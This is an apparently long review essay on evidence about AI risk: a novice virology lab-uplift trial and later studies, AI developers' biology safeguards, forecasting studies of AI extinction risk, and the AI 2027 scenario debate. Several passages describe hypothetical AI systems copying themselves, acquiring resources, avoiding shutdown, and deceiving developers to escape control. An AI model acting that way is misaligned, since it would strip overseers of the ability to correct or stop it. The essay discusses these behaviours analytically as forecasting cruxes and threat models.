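Experts write the questions in the virology test, but the beginners in the trial had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, judge the answer and carry it out in the laboratory. A model that answers an expert's question correctly may be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

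The participants' behaviour supports this explanation. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. People who used AI more did no better on the cell task, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

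The disagreement about the trial is mostly over what held the beginners back. One possible obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only by practice. If that was the obstacle, a model with more knowledge of biology won't remove it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on this barrier, since they think the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which was expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on touch and a trained eye.

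The other possible explanation is bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. One of the core tasks began with a planning step done entirely at a computer, where AI should have been most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several options at once. Only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, according to the notebooks, and 12 people completed the task.

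Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, which is 21%, but the rate rises to 41% if only the 29 who planned well are counted. The higher figure probably overestimates the manual skill of the whole group, because those who planned well may also have been better with their hands. It still suggests that the models' mistakes account for part of the failure.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models also handled badly written questions, the kind beginners ask, much worse. SecureBio, which did the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND, helped to create the virology test and so has some stake in the matter, but the notebook count is fairly hard to dispute. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result has become more outdated with each new model.

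### Newer models and other users

The trial began with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Later studies partly show what has changed since.

The largest effect was on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. Some beginners with AI matched or exceeded experts, but as a group they tended to do worse than the models alone, so they weren't getting the full benefit of the AI even on computer tasks. The study did not test whether the same people could carry out the work in a laboratory.

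*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which beginners worked in a laboratory with a reasoning model. Hong and colleagues class it as a pilot-scale study, with ten participants at most, which is too few to support firm conclusions. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future trials could find greater uplift (the improvement in performance from using AI).

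Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In an essay for METR (2026), a co-author of the novice trial points out that the trial addressed only one threat, and that trials with teams of experts will be substantially harder to run. Such teams are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

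Anthropic ran a similar exercise before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams with relevant expertise had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in the time without AI. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

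The participants' statements call for some caution, because programmers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down. The feasibility scores are better evidence, and they suggest that AI speeds up the reading and the calculations much more than it improves the final plan.

The novice trial was also slow. According to the METR essay, it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four leading models while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can apply to every model. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

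The cheaper tests need that checking. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index, to biology benchmarks and found that many of the tasks were no longer informative. The recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks, though the link between these tasks and harm is still theoretical.

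### Did people update as they had said they would?

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about the risk of an epidemic as well as the trial. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% probability to a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

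Lowering the risk estimate makes sense because most forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. The reduction of about a third is modest but not trivial. Leaving the estimate unchanged could also be reasonable for a forecaster who had predicted the result or who thought that beginners' laboratory skills have little to do with epidemics.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if half did. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. The smaller increase in risk is sensible, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, on accidents, and on many steps that the trial left out.

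People forecast a 0.3% risk if a trial found a 5% success rate, and a 0.2% risk after seeing such a result. These figures are not comparable enough to show that people changed their forecasts as they had said they would. The hypothetical trial used 2026 models, and a poor result from those would be more reassuring than one from mid-2025 models. Twelve people had also dropped out, and those who remained had seen one another's forecasts and three more months of news, either of which could have changed their own.

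The experts look worse when their forecasts are compared with the institute's earlier study. In that study, the median expert gave an estimate of 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI did so in April 2025, but the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a starting estimate of 0.3%. The later question counted economic damage as well as deaths, which should if anything have made the probability higher.

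However, these were different groups. Some of the later group may not have known about o3's score. Others may have thought that companies' new safeguards offset it, or that the test was a poor guide to real danger, a judgement the trial supports. Finding out whether people update as they say they will would require asking the same 46 experts the same question again and comparing each person's answer with what they said before.

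The differences between forecasters were also far larger than the changes in their forecasts. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold spread. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, perhaps because the trial had resolved some of the disagreement, or perhaps only because forecasters moved towards the group's answers after seeing them.

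After the trial, most forecasters expected slow progress. The median forecaster thought 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts call for caution because participants in the earlier study predicted that the virology result would come at least five years later than it did.

### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without waiting for a trial. The novice trial began a month later and included Claude Opus 4 with its filters off.

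The trial's result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. The result is compatible with AI making success up to 2.6 times as likely, and nobody had it in May. The METR essay gives practical reasons for acting first. Filters take months to build, so a company that starts only when a trial finds a danger will be late. Early use also gives engineers time to reduce false alarms.

The same filters also stop legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company continued to bar work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A reduction of that size suggests that most of the requests blocked earlier were not dangerous.

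A week later, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards too. Its biological filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and the company downgraded its own verdict from February, as *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts. The disclosure does not show that any contractor misused the models. But the forecasters had lowered their estimates from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that companies actually had precautions in place.

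Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It came to the same view on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 two months later.

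The public gets Fable, which has the same underlying model but strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting relies heavily on credentials. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. The results of a trial with beginners offer no reassurance about scientists like these.

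OpenAI has also moved beyond tests of knowledge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights two evaluations. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. Both are harder to saturate than a multiple-choice test, but neither includes a human user, and users' difficulties explained much of the gap between o3's score and the trial's results.

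Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, though he doubted that Anthropic's method would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also asked how high a score would have changed the company's decision. Anthropic could answer as the forecasters did, by writing down before the next exercise which result would change its mind.

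## Two attempts to make forecasters agree on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the first of those surveys on epidemic risk, has also asked what evidence would change people's minds about whether AI will destroy humanity this century. It held a big tournament in 2022 and ran a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Both times, well-informed people argued for weeks, but their views hardly converged.

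### The tournament and its sequel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and the climate, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

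Some readers blamed the format, suspecting that many superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree.

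Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, during which they had to summarise that person's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

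| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

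### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. The participants then made forecasts on 33 of these, taking about ten minutes for each, and on four fuller questions, taking about an hour for each. For each crux, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". The organisers used the averaging rule to work out the probability of a catastrophe after a "no".

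Rosenberg and colleagues used two scores. The value of information measures how much one person can expect to learn from the answer. It is based on the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. If a catastrophe occurs, someone who said 20% scores ln 0.20, or −1.61, and someone who said 28% does better with −1.27. The value of a question is the average improvement in this score:

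value = P(C) × D(u₁, u) + P(not C) × D(u₀, u)

D(a, b) = a × ln(a / b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − b))

C is a "yes" answer to the crux, u is the person's present probability of catastrophe, and u₁ and u₀ are the probabilities after a "yes" and a "no". D is how much someone who now believes a would expect to lose by keeping the old estimate b.

In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The formula gives this question a value of 0.0104. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.50, so the question provides about 2% of the most she could learn. The concerned group's best questions scored about the same.

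The value of discrimination measures whether the answer to a question would bring two people closer together. Suppose one person is at 20% and would move to 24% after a "yes" or 16% after a "no", while a sceptic is at 0.12% and would move to 0.5% or 0.08%. They are now 19.9 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to 23.5 points and a "no" would narrow it to 15.9. Both people would be reacting sensibly, and a "yes" would quadruple the sceptic's estimate, but they would still disagree widely. Whether a "yes" brings them closer also depends on the scale, because it would widen the gap in percentage points but reduce the ratio between their estimates from 167 to 48.

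The real results look much the same. One of the strongest cruxes asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For this question, the pair in the middle of the 121 possible pairs were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
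|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The organisers combined the two estimates of the chance of a "yes" into one of about 22%. On their logarithmic scale, they would then expect the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points. A plain weighted average of the two gaps is 21.7 points, a reduction of 1.0 point.

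Yael cannot expect her estimate to rise or fall on average, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, her present estimate. The expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that a "yes" is less likely. Even if Blake's 15% is right, the average gap after the answer is 20.9 points, a reduction of only 8%.

Some of this follows from the sceptics' low starting point, since under the averaging rule someone at 0.12% can expect at most a 1.2% chance of rising to 10%. But a larger effect was still possible. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters, at 1% and 40%, who both think that AI-driven explosive growth by 2030 would make catastrophe 90% likely. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with the first giving it a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. None of the questions in the study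 came close to that.

### Capabilities and dangerous behaviour

The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so the averaging rule need not hold for them.

| By 2030 | Chance of "yes": sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' risk after "yes" / "no" | Concerned group's risk after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
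| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| AI alone writes published review articles and top-ten apps | 5% / 20% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |

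Questions about progress in AI's abilities mostly made little difference. The questions about articles and apps and about economic growth had no value for the median member of either group. Both groups already expected very capable AI, so seeing the trend continue can't do much to settle their disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

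The mathematics question, which covered the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, now appears to have been answered "yes". Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Anthropic's model Claude. A panel would still have to confirm that the proof meets the question's terms. In 2023 both groups thought such a result by 2030 unlikely, and neither expected it to change their view of the risk much. Someone who became far more worried about extinction because of the proof therefore reacted quite differently from how these participants had predicted they themselves would.

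Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour mattered more. The METR question, counting its quick and longer versions together, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold after a "yes". But the sceptics thought a "yes" very unlikely, so most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if nothing was found. An assessment like METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) could settle this question, but the answer would be "yes" only if it found that models have all three abilities under real or closely simulated conditions. The forecasting study identifies its participants only by aliases, so it would be hard to tell from public statements whether any of them has changed their estimates since.

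Each group's own best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would be much less worried if the safety researchers were, but this would not affect the median sceptic. For the middle pair on that question, the answer was expected to increase the disagreement by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would have good evidence for changing their minds, rather than planning to follow the crowd.

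The same event can raise one person's estimate of AI risk and lower another's. One of the four fuller questions, with a later deadline than the rest, was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would mean a lower risk, because it would show that people had kept that AI under control. The other four thought it would not change the risk. An economist's forecast of explosive growth is therefore not necessarily evidence for either side.

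The conditional forecasts are best treated as rough, because people may not know what would change their minds. One question was about two escalating disasters caused by AI. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The group also said that particular AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet news about policy was the main reason they gave for lowering them during the project.

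### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons the groups might disagree: they had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things after 2030, or they differed about matters well beyond AI.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. At the end, each side could fairly describe the other's main arguments. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the other group. Both sides had clearly listened, but they may not have understood each other as well as the matching lists suggest.

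The weakness of the cruxes is evidence that different expectations for 2030 are not the main cause of the disagreement. It doesn't rule that out, because nobody asked participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together, as often happens in AI progress. There may also be a better question that nobody thought to ask.

Expectations about the more distant future explain much more. Participants estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being:

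| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups nearly agreed over a thousand years. (The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.) They disagreed mainly about timing and about how bad the outcome would be. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would need people for a long time, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They also thought it would be very difficult to kill everyone.

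The agreement over a thousand years supports only limited conclusions, because nobody has shown that people can forecast even a few decades ahead on such questions, and the participants themselves had little confidence in these numbers. For a government deciding what to do this decade, a danger in 2040 also differs greatly from one in 2700, because the later date leaves time to learn and correct mistakes.

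The last explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics distrusted.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi described this as a difference in what each side takes as the default. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five and each has a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned person lists the things that must go right. If there are five and each has a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the risk is about 23%. The inputs are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the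 two groups' starting medians. Neither calculation is reliable unless each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, an AI that had already deceived its developers and escaped their control would be more likely to succeed at the next step.

Readers on the forum disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One asked whether the concerned group relies on long arguments about most subjects or only about AI, since doing so only for AI would look like special pleading. Another suggested that the group has to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why the future will be different, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened.

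A third reader accepted this but thought it did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader thought that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not good enough. The reader also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting to a risk of 2% or 3%.

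That last objection is reasonable as a general rule, but it depends on the superforecasters being good at forecasting AI. In 2023 there was little evidence on that either way.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters much more so:

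| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
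| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to what happened, though they too were surprised. The four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably get all four wrong. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was and far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air, and the experts were further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

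Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. This is encouraging for people who use trend data, but the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. They might do much worse at predicting the kind of sudden change that the concerned group fears.

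Short-run forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So the superforecasters' poor results on AI weaken the claim that everyone should defer to them about extinction, but they don't show that the concerned group is right. The test is also fairly weak. It used 38 questions, several of them about hydrogen or carbon capture, so it could easily have missed a real link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk. Many more questions are due to be resolved in 2030.

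### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. An early question asked panellists what share of the panel would later judge that a given scenario had come closest to the truth. The institute wrongly reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. The two can be very different, since someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect 30% of the other panellists to judge it rapid. The institute corrected its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics, including a writer called titotal, explained the error.

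In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organised debate. New developments may have done more than argument to bring the groups together, but the question was about AI's importance, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about its dangers.

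The same survey suggests that forecasters still expect slower progress than the trend implies. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take about 1.4 doublings, which is five months at METR's faster growth rate and ten at its slower one, or between October 2026 and March 2027. The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. The superforecasters thus expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the pattern in 2022.

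In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The paper gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

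| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers give capabilities a larger role than the 2023 cruxes did. An expert who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%, and would move to 10% or 2% on learning which was true. The difference from 2023 is understandable, because a scenario combines many changes in AI, whereas each crux described only one, and because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much easier to imagine than one that kills everyone. Panellists explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is also why the slope of a trend might matter separately from the level it reaches. But the answers don't show that learning the speed of progress would narrow the disagreement between worried and unworried people, since both might raise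 their estimates.

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. So the superforecasters accept that AI can do serious harm, and their scepticism in the earlier studies was about extinction.

The next survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also covers the possible gains from rapid progress, which include ten more years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from disease. Faster progress therefore raises both the estimated risk and the benefits that slowing down could forgo, so a forecast of risk or benefits alone is a poor guide to policy.

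### Does any of this change decisions?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* was written in 2026 by a prominent amateur forecaster. The author had been the top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold for about a year, and so had more to gain from praising forecasting than from criticising it. The essay argues that effective altruists became enamoured of forecasting and kept funding it although it has not proved very useful. It calls forecasting a solution seeking a problem, because its supporters ask how to use forecasts in decisions instead of starting with a decision and asking what would help. In a later exchange, someone guessed that the total spent was around $100 million.

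People who work in the field replied that forecasts have influenced AI companies' safety policies and advice to governments, but that most of the details are confidential. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and some people doubted that the companies would have acted differently without the forecasts. The tournament provides a better public example. It helped prompt a funder to pay for new AI benchmarks, because participants expected models to saturate the old ones soon and did not think those tests would settle arguments about AI's impact. Defenders also compared forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose effects are just as hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but it only shows that funders should scrutinise all of them equally closely.

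Each side of the dispute can draw some support from the two background studies. The studies did not produce a risk estimate that a legislator could rely on, since the two medians for 2100 still differ by a factor of more than 150. But they showed that a funder probably couldn't settle the argument with one more capability benchmark. The disagreement may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Forecasts that compare possible actions, such as the two precautions in the survey on epidemic risk, are closer to what the essay's author asks for.

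A carefully worded question can also exclude relevant events. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count towards the question because the models had already been released. An official who wanted to know whether governments would start to intervene would have learned more from the news than from how the question was resolved.

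AI may soon make forecasts far cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. With cheaper forecasts, a study like the one in 2023 could test thousands of cruxes, including combinations of events, rather than being limited to 33 quick questions.

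But scoring a crux depends on conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges. These forecasts are hard to check, because if someone forecasts what will follow a "yes" and the answer is "no", nobody finds out whether the forecast was good. Public scenarios such as *AI 2027* avoid part of this difficulty by describing one dated course of events, which readers can compare with what happens.

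## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two teams looked at the same rising benchmark scores and published opposite accounts of what would follow. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), presents a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. The first team now calls for pausing or slowing frontier development. The second rejects probability estimates of AI catastrophe and thinks that restricting access to AI would make its dangers worse.

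*AI 2027* follows one of many possible paths, with one ending in which companies race on and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was not a recommendation. Eli Lifland, one of the team, recalled in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goal the AI develops in the story. Any single guess about such a detail is unlikely to be right.

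### From coding tasks to superintelligence

The AI 2027 scenario depends on the arrival of a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system of which a company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could therefore run 6,000 copies, which would do as much coding as 180,000 people.

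Such a system can write the code for an experiment but may not be good at choosing which experiment to run. Once AI is good at that too, a company no longer needs human researchers. Recursive self-improvement follows, and in the scenario AI progresses from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

To date the first step, Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's time-horizon trend. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and used a central estimate of 4.5 months for the doubling time. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of work, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their central estimates lead to the following dates, before any adjustment for cost,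 speed or AI's own help with the research:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

AI 2027 gives two reasons to expect growth in AI time horizons to accelerate. Horizons had already grown faster since 2024 than before, and for people, the increase in difficulty from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than from a one-day task to a two-day task. AI 2027 acknowledges that the second reason might not apply to AI.

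Their other method started from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, and then how long it would take to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. One gap was working without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of the goal. Lifland thought closing it would take six months at the 2024 rate of progress, and professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch thought 18. Across all the gaps, Lifland's central estimates add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75.

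After allowing for factors outside both methods, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, Lifland gave 2030 and FutureSearch gave 2033. AI 2027 is set in 2027 because that was the most likely single year, which can come well before the median. For example, if the chances are 5% before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

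In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2027*, a member of the team explained that they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published its chart. The chart gave them a way to calculate a date they already found plausible.

### Three speeds of change

Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute that AI methods have improved quickly. They argue that a new method has to be turned into a product, and that people have to change how they work before the product matters much. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect slow economic effects however fast the methods improve.

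Tests mostly measure the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. But the exam rewards recalling facts, which language models do well, and a lawyer's most valuable work has no single correct answer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. In METR's November tests of untidy tasks, models designed useless experiments, which fits this pattern.

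Building a product takes longer when mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but they took more than two decades to develop, because a company can put them into harder traffic only after they are safe in easier traffic. The company Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

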